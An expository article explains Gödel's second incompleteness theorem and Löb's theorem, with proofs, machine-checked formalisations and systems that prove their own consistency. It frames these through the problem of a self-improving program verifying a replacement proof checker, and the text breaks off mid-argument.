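# Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and why a self-improving system cannot prove its own rewritten proof system sound

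## What does a program have to prove before it replaces its own prover?

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A formal system is a language with axioms and rules of inference, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem, from 1955, implies that such a system also cannot prove the general claim that whatever it proves is true. AI researchers took up these results from mathematical logic because of one design for a self-improving machine that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is safe.

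Suppose a program takes an action only when its built-in proof checker has accepted a proof that the action is safe. One possible action is to delete that checker and install a faster one. Everything the program does afterwards will depend on what the new checker accepts, so the designer has to decide what the program must prove before making the switch. The designer could require a proof that the new checker accepts only statements the old one would also have accepted, given a long enough proof, that it never accepts a contradiction, or that whatever it accepts is true.

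Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis wrote for his doctorate, can replace its own proof checker, as Davis and Myreen (2015) describe in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. Its core is 1,700 lines of code, and the first 800 define the original checker. A command named "switch" installs a new checker written by the user. Before the command takes effect, the user must get the current checker to accept a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim: for every text that the new checker accepts as a proof, there exists a fully detailed proof of the same formula that the original checker accepts. The new checker allows shorter proofs because it can take in one step what the original needed a long series of steps to establish. The fidelity claim does not concern consistency or truth. Davis and Myreen used a separate prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound.

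Whether a self-improving machine could make do with fidelity alone depends on what the other two properties add, and these need exact definitions.

### Formal systems and proof checkers

A formal system is useful here because a machine can check its proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, a formal system must have an algorithm for deciding whether a statement is an axiom, and another for deciding whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The checker tests every step without using the meaning of the formulas. For example, one of Milawa's rules permits the step from B to "A or B". The function for this rule checks that the conclusion has the form "A or B", that the sub-proof established B, and that A is a well-formed formula. Finding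 a proof is much harder than checking one, since a search may run forever if no proof exists.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the usual set of axioms for the natural numbers. It has a few axioms for zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction: if zero has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has infinitely many induction axioms, one for every property its language can express, but a routine mechanical check can tell whether a statement is one of them. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is far stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics. Below, T stands for any system of this sort that includes at least a modest amount of arithmetic.

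### Statements and proofs as numbers

The language of PA refers only to numbers, so PA can prove things about proofs only if they are encoded as numbers. Gödel found a way to encode them.

The numbering in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* (2007) makes a small example possible. It gives the symbol "0" the number 1, the symbol "1" the number 2, and the symbol "=" the number 5. To code a formula, one takes the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) and raises each to the number of the corresponding symbol. The formula "0 = 0" has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 1, so its code is

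2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2 × 243 × 5 = 2,430.

The false formula "0 = 1" has the symbol numbers 1, 5, 2, so its code is 2 × 243 × 25 = 12,150. Decoding is also mechanical, because every number factors into primes in only one way. Factoring 2,430, for example, gives the exponents 1, 5, 1, which stand for the formula "0 = 0".

A proof is a list of formulas, and the same method turns the list of their codes into a single number. These numbers are very large (the one-line proof "0 = 0" would have the code 2 to the power 2,430, which has 732 digits), but nobody has to write them out. Every operation on texts, including checking a proof, now has a counterpart in arithmetic. Gödel defined forty-five numerical relations, each in terms of the ones before it, for properties such as being the code of a formula or an axiom. The forty-fifth is Prf(x, y), which holds when x is the code of a proof of the formula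 with code y. Davis and Myreen remark that Gödel had in effect written a proof checker before electronic computers existed.

The provability predicate is built from Prf. "T proves φ" means that some proof of φ exists, which in arithmetic becomes "there is a number x such that Prf(x, y)", where y is the code of φ. This is usually abbreviated □φ. For example, "T proves that 0 = 0" becomes the claim that some number x stands in the relation Prf to 2,430, the code of "0 = 0". Such claims are sentences of arithmetic, and T itself may or may not be able to prove them.

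Given two particular numbers, T can always settle whether Prf holds between them, much as a program can by running the checker. □φ is different because it covers all possible proofs. If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, since the code of the proof serves as the example. But if T does not prove φ, no finite amount of searching will reveal this, and T may be unable to prove that φ is unprovable.

The consistency of T can also be written as a sentence of arithmetic, called Con(T). A contradictory system proves everything, including "0 = 1", so Con(T) only has to state that "0 = 1" has no proof in T. In the coding above, Con(T) is the claim that no number is the code of a proof of formula 12,150. Spelling this out in full takes a lot of work. Paulson (2021) gives the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*,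 and he notes that the definitions needed just to state the theorem amount to a computer program many pages long.

### Consistency and soundness

If a proof checker controls actions, its proof system must at least be consistent. In an inconsistent system, every action has a proof that it is safe and a proof that it is not, and the checker will accept both.

Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, which for arithmetic means statements true of the ordinary natural numbers. A sound system is always consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can prove falsehoods, as long as it never also proves their negations. This matters for a program that acts on proofs, because a checker built on a consistent but unsound system might accept a proof that a disastrous rewrite is harmless, and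 no contradiction would ever reveal the error.

Writing soundness down inside T is awkward. One would like a single sentence to the effect that every provable statement is true, but Gödel discovered on the way to his theorems that arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth. If it could, one could construct a version of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") within it. Logicians therefore use an infinite family of sentences, one for each statement φ:

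if □φ, then φ.

This is the soundness schema, which logicians also call a reflection principle. It includes consistency as a special case. When φ is "0 = 1", the schema becomes "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since T can prove that 0 is not equal to 1, this amounts to the claim that T does not prove "0 = 1", which is Con(T). A system that proved every instance of its own soundness schema would therefore also prove its own consistency.

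People who build provers tend to treat the quality of the code separately from the soundness of the logic. Davis and Myreen list three things that must hold before anyone should rely on a prover: its logic is sound, its source code follows that logic faithfully, and the underlying software runs the code correctly. Paulson argues that builders should worry about the code and leave the logic to logicians. He rejects the view that a proof checker cannot be verified in its own logic. Whether a program correctly implements a set of rules is, he argues, an ordinary question about software, to which Gödel's theorems are irrelevant. This seems right, and it is why Milawa's fidelity claim can be proved. But someone must still judge the logic itself. Paulson observes that mathematicians accept ZFC with little justification beyond intuition and experience. A machine that rewrites itself unattended has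 no one to make that judgement, unless its designers made it in advance.

### Hilbert's programme

People hoped to settle such matters by proof long before there were computers. Around 1900, mathematicians found paradoxes in early set theory and came to disagree about which arguments involving infinite collections they could trust. In the early 1920s, the German mathematician David Hilbert proposed writing all of mathematics as a formal system, then proving that the system never yields a contradiction, using only elementary reasoning about finite objects. The plan looked feasible because proofs are finite strings of symbols, even when they describe infinite sets. A sceptic about infinite sets would have no grounds for objecting to such a consistency proof.

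Gödel's 1931 result ended this hope in its original form. Suppose PA could prove that ZFC is consistent. ZFC contains all of PA's arithmetic, so any contradiction in PA would carry over to ZFC, and PA can prove this. PA could then prove its own consistency, which the second theorem forbids. John von Neumann saw this consequence before Gödel did, and wrote to him in the autumn of 1930 that "there is no rigorous justification for classical mathematics". Gödel took a few years to accept that he had refuted this part of Hilbert's programme.

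Von Neumann's conclusion arguably went too far. The theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it leaves open whether people can show that the system is consistent by some other conclusive argument. For example, ZFC proves that PA is consistent. But anyone who accepts that proof is relying on ZFC, and proving ZFC consistent takes a stronger system. Hilbert wanted a weak system to prove a strong one consistent. A program that replaces its checker with another of the same strength only needs to prove a system as strong as its own consistent, but the theorem rules that out too.

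### Why a designer might want proofs

These difficulties raise the question of why anyone would insist on proofs, since most software, including most theorem provers, relies on testing and review. Davis and Myreen concede that such provers are usually reliable, despite the occasional bug that lets through a false theorem, and that obsessing over correctness is probably unwise.

The case for requiring proofs is largely that small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a fatal flaw, the chance that the program is still intact after a thousand rewrites is about 37%. Keeping the total risk over a million rewrites to 1% would require a risk per rewrite of roughly one in a hundred million, and establishing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 300 million random trials without a failure. A proof covers every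 input at once, whereas the trials would have to resemble the situations that later versions will meet, which is hard to arrange for versions that do not exist yet. Interviewed in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton 2019), the DeepMind researcher Ramana Kumar says that a program's effects on the world include those of all its descendants, so the safety of the first version depends on every version that could come after it.

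Errors in a checker are also unusually hard to undo, because the checker decides which later changes go through. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) identifies a basic problem with provers that verify themselves, which is that a bug in the prover may make it possible to "prove" that the prover has no bug. The best available remedy is to make the first checker small enough for a person to inspect. Even a correct proof applies only to a mathematical model of the machine, and engineers still have to establish whether the physical hardware behaves like the model.

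What the designer should have the program prove depends partly on the new version's abilities. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares discuss how a program could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. Such a program can hardly work through its successor's decisions one by one in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that if the successor's checker accepts a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe. Fidelity guarantees only that if the new checker accepts φ, the old system proves φ. To conclude φ itself, the program needs the soundness schema for the old system, which is the system it is reasoning in.

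## Why can a consistent system prove neither its own consistency nor its own soundness?

The program cannot derive this schema in the system it reasons in. Löb's theorem shows that a system of the usual kind proves "if □φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it already proves, so these instances yield no new theorems. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which φ is a contradiction. The proofs of the two theorems are short and nearly identical, and both use three facts about the provability predicate and a method for constructing sentences that refer to their own code numbers.

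### What the second theorem requires

Let T be a consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic and whose theorems a program can list. Let Con(T) be the consistency sentence formed with a standard provability predicate for T. Then T does not prove Con(T), by the second theorem.

Any system with a proof checker meets the listing requirement. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, writes such a checker in a few lines of pseudocode. A program can run this checker on 0, 1, 2 and so on, treating each number as the code of a supposed proof, and print the last line of every proof that passes. The theorem needs some requirement of this kind. If every true sentence of arithmetic were taken as an axiom, the resulting system would be consistent and would settle every arithmetical question, but no program could recognise its axioms. No formula of arithmetic could define them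 either, so there would be no sentence Con(T) to prove.

The theorem requires only a small amount of arithmetic. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) requires T to include a system called IΣ₁, which has the basic laws of addition, multiplication and order but allows induction only for properties of the form "there is a number such that ...", where a bounded search can check what follows. PA, with its unrestricted induction, is far stronger than necessary. The theorem also applies to ZFC, whose axioms are about sets, because arithmetic can be translated into the language of sets. Some systems too weak to meet the requirement can prove a form of their own consistency.

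The provability predicate has to be a standard one because T must be able to prove certain things about it, and a predicate can pick out the right statements without meeting that requirement. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined an alternative predicate that counts a proof of φ only if no proof of "not φ" has a smaller code number. For a consistent system, Rosser's predicate holds of exactly the same statements as the ordinary one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that T proves the "consistency" sentence formed with it.

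### Three facts about provability

"φ → ψ" means "if φ, then ψ", "φ ↔ ψ" means that each implies the other, and "¬φ" means "not φ". The symbol ⊥ stands for the false statement "0 = 1". Con(T) is then ¬□⊥, or equivalently □⊥ → ⊥, since denying a statement amounts to claiming that it implies something false.

Gödel only outlined a proof of the second theorem in 1931. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first detailed proof in 1939. It covered only PA and used a rather awkward list of requirements on the provability predicate. In 1955, Martin Löb replaced these with the three that logicians now use, usually called the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions.

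| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If T proves φ, then T proves □φ | Whatever T proves, it also proves to be provable |
| C2 | T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | T proves that if φ → ψ and φ are both provable, then so is ψ |
| C3 | T proves □φ → □□φ | T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable |

C1 holds because □φ means that some number codes a proof of φ, and the code of an actual proof is such a number. C2 is nearly as easy to show. Joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ. Salehi (2017) observes in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness* that T only has to prove that joining two texts always yields a text.

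C3 is an implication that resembles C1, but it is much harder to establish because there is no actual proof of φ to start from. T must prove, for an arbitrary number x, that if x codes a proof of φ, then some other number codes a proof that φ is provable. In effect, the argument for C1 has to be repeated inside T.

According to Salehi, every existing proof of C3 derives it from a more general result. The sentence □φ is a Σ₁ sentence, meaning that it states that some number has a property that a program can check. T proves every true Σ₁ sentence, since one can search for the number and verify that it has the property. The general result is that T itself proves σ → □σ for every Σ₁ sentence σ. *Back to Basics* (Smith, 2009) outlines the argument, which starts with the simplest formulas and works up to more complex ones. Carrying it out in T requires T's induction axioms. The textbook chapter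 *The Unprovability of Consistency* omits the details, which it estimates would take about a dozen pages. The argument does not extend to claims of unprovability, because no finite search can confirm them.

A formula can satisfy all three conditions without expressing provability. The textbook chapter gives the example "x is the code of a sentence". Applied to this formula, the second theorem shows only that T does not prove that "0 = 1" fails to be a sentence. To show that T cannot prove its own consistency, we need a formula that satisfies the conditions and is also true of exactly the provable statements. Smith explains that we can construct one by following the definition of a proof step by step, provided that T has induction for Σ₁ properties.

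### A sentence about its own code number

The method for making sentences refer to themselves is called the diagonal lemma. Gödel used a special case of it in 1931, and Rudolf Carnap found the general version in 1934. It states that for every formula A(x) with one variable there is a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(d), where d is the code number of D.

The construction works by putting a formula's own code number into the formula. Suppose for illustration that a formula F(x) has the code number 50. If one replaces x by 50, the result is the sentence F(50), which has a code number of its own. Let diag be the function that leads from the first code to the second, so that diag(50) is the code of F(50). Since a program can calculate diag, T can prove what its value is for any particular number. The sentence D then takes three steps:

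1. Let B(x) be the formula "the number diag(x) has the property A".
2. Let b be the code number of B(x).
3. Let D be the sentence B(b), which states that diag(b) has the property A.

By the definition of diag, the number diag(b) is the code of B(b), and B(b) is D. T can prove this by calculation, so it also proves that D holds if and only if the code of D has the property A. We write the formula B(x) first, then compute its code, and then form D, so the construction is not circular.

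Gödel's sentence G results from taking A to be the property of not being provable, so that T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

If T is consistent, it does not prove G. If T did prove G, then by C1 it would also prove □G. But from G and the equivalence above, T would prove ¬□G, so T would be inconsistent. This is half of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The other half, that T does not prove ¬G either, needs a slightly stronger assumption than consistency for this particular sentence.

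The lemma guarantees only that T proves G equivalent to ¬□G, not that the two have the same meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore advises caution about the usual popular description of G as meaning "I am not provable". Smith's notes illustrate the difference with the consistency sentence, Con(T). T also proves Con(T) ↔ ¬□Con(T), so Con(T) is related to its own unprovability exactly as G is. But Con(T) is a statement about proofs of "0 = 1", and nobody would read it as a statement about itself.

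### The proof of the second theorem

The argument that a consistent T does not prove G is elementary enough to carry out in T itself, so T proves that if T is consistent, then G is unprovable. The derivation below follows *The Unprovability of Consistency*, and T proves every formula in the middle column.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | G → (□G → ⊥) | Half of the equivalence for G, with ¬□G written as □G → ⊥ |
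| 2 | □(G → (□G → ⊥)) | C1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □G → □(□G → ⊥) | C2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □G → (□□G → □⊥) | C2 again, from line 3 |
| 5 | □G → □□G | C3 |
| 6 | □G → □⊥ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬□⊥ → ¬□G | Line 6 turned round: if ⊥ is not provable, G is not provable |
| 8 | Con(T) → G | Line 7, since ¬□⊥ is Con(T) and ¬□G is equivalent to G |

A proof of G would yield proofs both that G is provable (line 5) and that G is not provable (line 3), which together give a contradiction. Line 8 completes the theorem. If T proved Con(T), it would also prove G. A consistent T does not prove G, so it does not prove Con(T).

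The only difficult step in the proof is line 5, because it relies on C3, which takes a long argument to establish. In 1973 Robert Jeroslow found a proof of the theorem that doesn't use C2, but Löb's theorem still needs all three conditions.

T also proves the converse of line 8. A contradiction implies everything, so if "0 = 1" were provable, G would be provable too. Hence if G is not provable, T is consistent. T therefore proves that G, the sentence from the diagonal lemma, is equivalent to Con(T).

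The same reasoning works for any statement φ. If T proved that φ is unprovable, it would prove that at least one statement is unprovable, which implies that T is consistent. So a consistent T never proves a sentence of the form ¬□φ, even when φ is in fact unprovable. For example, T cannot prove that its checker will never accept a proof that a given action is safe, even if T proves that the action would be disastrous.

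### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the opposite of Gödel's sentence. The diagonal lemma also supplies a sentence H such that T proves H ↔ □H. It is not obvious whether T proves H. The equivalence would hold if H were true and provable, and equally if it were false and unprovable. Löb's answer, in 1955, was that T does prove H. A referee pointed out that his argument established something more general, and Löb credited the general theorem to this anonymous referee, who was Henkin himself. The theorem is:

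If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

H is an immediate application, since T proves □H → H.

The proof resembles Curry's paradox, a paradox about truth named after Haskell Curry. Let S be the sentence "if S is true, then 0 = 1". Suppose S is true. Then, as S states, if S is true, 0 = 1. Since we supposed that S is true, 0 = 1. This shows that if S is true, then 0 = 1. That is what S states, so S is true, and therefore 0 = 1. The same argument would work for any other conclusion.

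The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because arithmetic cannot define truth. It can define provability, however, and most of the reasoning still works with "provable" in place of "true". The only missing step is from "φ is provable" to φ, and the assumption of Löb's theorem supplies it.

For the proof, suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "if x is the code of a provable statement, then φ", gives a sentence S such that T proves

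S ↔ (□S → φ).

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → (□S → φ) | Half of the equivalence for S |
| 2 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | C1, from line 1 |
| 3 | □S → □(□S → φ) | C2, from line 2 |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | C2 again, from line 3 |
| 5 | □S → □□S | C3 |
| 6 | □S → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The assumption |
| 8 | □S → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S | Line 8 and the other half of the equivalence |
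| 10 | □S | C1, from line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 repeat the earlier proof with φ in place of ⊥. This proof first uses the assumption at line 7, and four lines later T has proved φ outright.

The second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The assumption is then □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con(T), and the conclusion is ⊥. So if T proves its own consistency, it proves that 0 = 1.

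Conversely, Löb's theorem follows from the second theorem. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ but does not prove φ. Then adding ¬φ to T as an axiom causes no contradiction. In the enlarged system, ¬φ and □φ → φ together imply ¬□φ, which states that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to saying that the enlarged system is consistent. The enlarged system would therefore prove its own consistency, which contradicts the second theorem.

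### Which instances of the soundness schema are provable

If T proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because a conditional holds whenever its conclusion does. Löb's theorem gives the converse, so T proves the instance of its own soundness schema for φ if and only if it proves φ.

An instance of soundness can be trivially true and still be unprovable in PA. Goodstein's theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers always end at zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 with methods that go beyond PA, and Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does not prove the sentence "if PA proves Goodstein's theorem, then Goodstein's theorem holds" either. This sentence does not claim that PA proves the theorem, and it is true simply because the theorem is true.

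Even if a designer asks only for the instances of the schema in which φ has a very simple form, those instances still imply Con(T), because they include the one for "0 = 1".

Löb's theorem concerns which conditionals of the form □φ → φ T can prove. It is easily confused with a claim about a rule, that whenever T proves □φ, it also proves φ. If T is sound, the rule holds, because any □φ that T proves is true, which means that T has a proof of φ. This argument is made from outside T and starts from an actual proof of □φ. To prove the schema, T itself would have to prove the conditionals as theorems, without yet having any proof of □φ. The textbook chapter sets the claim about the rule as an exercise that uses the soundness of PA, and the claim fails for some systems that are consistent but unsound.

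### A consistent system that proves falsehoods

Let T be a consistent system, and form T* by adding the axiom ¬Con(T), which means that T is inconsistent. If T* were inconsistent, ¬Con(T) would lead to a contradiction in T, so T would prove Con(T). By the second theorem, T has no such proof, so T* is consistent.

T* is nevertheless unsound, because its new axiom is false. The axiom states that some number is the code of a proof in T that 0 = 1, and no number is. For each particular number, T* proves that it is not such a code, by following the steps of the checker. Logicians call a system ω-inconsistent when it proves that some number has a property but also proves, for each particular number, that it lacks that property. T* is still consistent, because deriving a contradiction would require combining infinitely many of these results, and every proof is finite. There are also structures in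 which all the theorems of T* hold. They contain extra "infinite" elements that come after all the ordinary numbers, and one of these elements satisfies the axiom's definition of a code for a proof that 0 = 1.

T* also proves itself inconsistent. It has all the axioms of T, so any proof of a contradiction in T would also be a proof in T*, and T* can prove this. Smith comments that a consistent theory manages to prove its own inconsistency "by speaking falsely". T* therefore not only fails to prove its soundness schema but refutes the instance for ⊥, because it proves that "0 = 1" is provable in T* and also proves that 0 is not equal to 1.

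The false theorems of T* can concern practical matters. Let P be a program that searches for a proof in T that 0 = 1 and stops when it finds one. P will run forever, but T* proves that it will stop. If a machine's proof checker used T*, and someone proposed running a dangerous process until P finishes, the checker would accept a proof that the process will end.

If T is sound, or at least proves no false Σ₁ sentences, it does not prove ¬Con(T) either, so Con(T) is undecidable in T. T* shows why Saitou and Noguchi need this stronger assumption for the second half of their theorem, while consistency is enough for the first.

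### What the theorem does not show

Even without the second theorem, a proof of Con(T) in T would give little reason to trust T. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the one that states its own consistency, so someone unsure whether T is consistent would learn nothing in its favour from such a proof. The theorem adds that, among systems that meet its conditions, only the inconsistent ones prove their own consistency. If a self-improving program found that its own checker accepted a proof of Con(T), its designers would have to conclude that the checker's logic was broken, or that the program's version of Con(T) did not express consistency in the standard way.

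The theorem gives no reason to doubt that a theory T, such as PA, is consistent. It assumes that T is consistent, and under that assumption Con(T) is true but T cannot prove it.

Whether a consistency statement can be proved also depends on the system used to prove it. Any sentence can be proved in a system that has it as an axiom, but some consistency proofs are more informative. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using a form of induction that extends past the natural numbers into the infinite ordinals. PA cannot justify this form of induction, though even some mathematicians who are wary of set theory accept it. Stronger systems can in general prove weaker ones consistent, and often sound.

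One can add Con(T) to T as a new axiom, but by the same theorem the resulting stronger system does not prove its own consistency sentence. One can then add that sentence too, and continue. *The Unprovability of Consistency* follows this process through infinitely many stages for ZFC. The theorem applies even to the system that combines all the finite stages, because a program can still recognise its axioms.

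In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded from this that nobody can consistently claim to see with certainty that the axioms and rules of a well-defined system are correct and also believe that the system contains all of mathematics. Anyone certain that the axioms are correct is equally certain that they are consistent, but the system does not prove their consistency. For people, this mostly means that mathematics can always be extended. A program whose every decision must come from a fixed T faces a more practical difficulty, because its designer's confidence in T cannot become a theorem of T.

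### Machine-checked proofs

Many presentations of the second theorem skip the proof of C3, but several people have checked it in full with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a proof that a person writes. Natarajan Shankar checked the first incompleteness theorem this way in 1986, and Paulson was later the first to check the second.

Paulson (2014), in *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems for the Theory of Hereditarily Finite Sets*, describes proving the theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle. He followed a detailed 2003 proof by Stanisław Świerczkowski, which uses a theory of finite sets instead of PA. The members of these sets are themselves finite sets, and so on down to the empty set. This makes coding easier, since one can represent a pair of objects directly as a set, without prime factorisation. Even so, proving the elementary properties of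 "is a subset of" inside the formal system took over 200 lines, and showing that substituting into a formula gives a unique result took about 600 more.

Paulson found a mistake of presentation in the standard accounts of C3. The proof has to deal with formulas that contain variables, and for each variable x it needs the code of an expression that names the value of x. Świerczkowski and George Boolos, who wrote a leading textbook, both treat this code as if it were a function of x, and they leave x itself in the coded formula. Paulson points out that this does not work because the value of x could be anything, including the code of a formula that contains another variable, and a later substitution for that variable might then alter it. He corrects the mistake by introducing a new variable x′ and explicitly assuming that x′ is the code of a name for x. Such a code contains no variables, so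 later substitutions do not change it. He considers the correct version, if anything, simpler to explain.

Paulson also closed a gap in Świerczkowski's argument, which relied on an ordering of all the finite sets. Defining that ordering inside the formal system seemed to require a lot of work. Paulson avoided it by proving two statements together by induction, one about membership and one about subsets, in under 450 lines. The errors were in a part of the proof that few authors write out and that readers had mostly taken on trust, and they don't cast doubt on the theorem itself.

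Popescu and Traytel's file *Abstract Formulation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, also in Isabelle, instead assumes the three conditions and a sentence with the property of G, then derives the theorem for any system that satisfies these assumptions. It also proves that a consistent system never proves a sentence of the form ¬□φ. The derivation takes only a few dozen lines, which confirms that little remains to be proved once C3 is established. The file does not show that PA or any other particular system satisfies the assumptions.

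The file also separates two roles that textbook proofs tend to merge, the system whose provability is at issue and the base system that proves facts about it. Salehi, who takes this distinction from Detlefsen, argues that PA can serve as the base for any T with mechanically listable theorems, even one that does not contain PA. For example, PA can prove that ZFC's proofs can be joined together. A modest system can therefore do the bookkeeping about proofs for a much stronger one. The second theorem concerns the case where one system fills both roles.

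Saitou and Noguchi carried out the whole proof for arithmetic in the proof assistant Lean. They describe earlier machine-checked versions as either abstract or not fully within arithmetic, and note, for instance, that Russell O'Connor had assumed several facts needed for the second theorem. They completed their proofs of both incompleteness theorems in September 2024, and they report that none of the code up to that point was generated by AI. They have also checked Löb's theorem and Robert Solovay's 1976 result that a simple system of rules for □, including Löb's theorem, captures every general law of provability in systems such as PA.

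Their main obstacle was the layering of formal systems. To derive C3 line by line, they would have had to write formal proofs about formal proofs inside arithmetic, with arithmetic defined inside Lean. They mostly avoided this by reasoning about structures in which the axioms of IΣ₁ hold. If a statement holds in every such structure, a standard theorem of logic guarantees that IΣ₁ proves it. They still had to build by hand a way to code finite sets of numbers through the binary digits of a single number, which required a formula that defines exponentiation using only addition, multiplication and bounded search. They also had to write out Con(T) as an explicit formula, since the theorem is about that sentence and not about consistency in the abstract.

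## Are there systems that do prove their own consistency?

Several formal systems prove a sentence that looks like a statement of their own consistency. They don't contradict the second theorem, because each system either fails to meet one of the theorem's conditions or proves something weaker than Con(T). These proofs would help a program replace its proof checker only if they justified trusting the new one.

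### Arithmetic without multiplication

The logician Dan Willard built systems that contain too little arithmetic for the second theorem to apply. They can prove that 6 × 7 = 42, but not that every pair of numbers has a product. Some versions cannot prove that every pair has a sum, or even that every number has a next one.

Willard's systems prove their own consistency because it is one of their axioms. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) calls this "an axiomatic declaration of self-consistency". The axiom states that no contradiction follows from the system's axioms, including this one. PA with such an axiom added would prove its own consistency, so by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. Willard proved, working outside his systems, that they are weak enough to remain consistent with the axiom included.

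Multiplication matters because it produces large numbers quickly. Doubling the number 2 ten times gives 2,048, which has 12 binary digits, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 1,025 digits. If we code texts as binary numbers, the code of two joined texts is roughly the product of their codes. The usual proof of the second theorem needs T to prove that any two proofs can be joined (condition C2), and a system that cannot prove that products exist cannot prove this either.

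A system that asserts its own consistency can keep more or less arithmetic depending on the kind of proof the assertion covers. Ordinary proofs, which Willard calls Hilbert proofs, may use any earlier theorem as a lemma. A semantic tableau proof establishes a statement by breaking its negation into simpler parts until every case contains a contradiction. It has no direct way to use lemmas, so it can be enormously longer.

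| What the system proves | Can it prove its own consistency? |
|---|---|
| Not even that every number has a next one | Yes, in several cases, for ordinary proofs |
| Every number has a next one | No natural system can for ordinary proofs |
| Every two numbers have a sum, but not that they have a product | Yes, in some cases, for tableau proofs |
| Every two numbers have a product | No natural system can, even for tableau proofs |

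A program could use one of these systems in its proof checker, but it could then prove very little about other programs. For example, if a program prints its input twice, the code number of the output is roughly the square of the code number of the input. A system that cannot prove that every number has a square therefore cannot prove that this program always finishes. Verifying a new checker involves many claims of this kind. The consistency axiom also gives the program no independent reason to trust the system, because the case for adding the axiom comes from Willard's proof in a stronger system.

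### Predicates that exclude contradictions by definition

In 1960 Solomon Feferman showed that PA proves a sentence about its own consistency if we describe its axioms in an unusual way. Normally, a number counts as the code of an axiom if it passes a mechanical test. Feferman also required that all the axioms with codes up to that number be jointly consistent. Since PA is consistent, both descriptions pick out the same axioms.

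PA can prove that the axioms meeting Feferman's description are consistent by considering two cases, without proving which one holds. If every initial part of the list of axioms is consistent, the whole list is too, since a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. If some initial part is inconsistent, the description excludes the axiom that first makes the list inconsistent and every axiom after it, so the remaining axioms are consistent.

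The resulting provability predicate satisfies C1 and C2 but not C3. We can confirm an ordinary claim of provability by finding the proof and checking it, but under Feferman's description we would also have to confirm that the axioms are consistent, which no finite search can do. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) cites a theorem of Feferman's showing that the predicate satisfies strong forms of all three conditions when the axioms are described in the ordinary way.

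This construction would not help a program, because its checker uses the mechanical test. PA proves Feferman's kind of consistency sentence even for a list of axioms that includes "0 = 1", since the description would leave that axiom out. A proof of the sentence is therefore no evidence that the real checker's axioms are consistent.

Rosser's predicate, which counts a proof of φ only if no proof of "not φ" has a smaller code, has a similar defect. PA has a proof that 0 is not equal to 1, with some code k. PA can verify case by case that no number below k codes a proof of "0 = 1", and any such proof with a code above k does not count, by definition. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) reports that PA proves the consistency sentence of every Rosser predicate, and that no Rosser predicate satisfies both C2 and C3. *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic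 modal logics* (2022) reports that some satisfy one of the two.

Unlike Feferman's description, Rosser's definition could be built into a working checker. Before accepting a proof, the checker would search all smaller codes for a proof of the opposite. This search would be extremely slow, but the checker could then prove that it will never accept "0 = 1". However, if its axioms were inconsistent, it would find proofs both that a rewrite is safe and that it is not, and would accept whichever proof had the smaller code.

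### A separate proof for each number

T can also prove something close to Con(T) with the standard provability predicate. Let C(g) be the statement that g is not the code of a proof of "0 = 1" in T. Con(T) is then the statement that C(g) holds for every g. T cannot prove this if it is consistent, but it does prove that

for every number g, □C(g).

In words, T proves that for every number g, T has a proof that g does not code a proof of a contradiction. The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck gives the argument in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. T can reason as follows about an arbitrary number g:

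1. Suppose g does not code a proof of "0 = 1". Running the checker on g confirms this, and T can prove the result of any such calculation. So □C(g).
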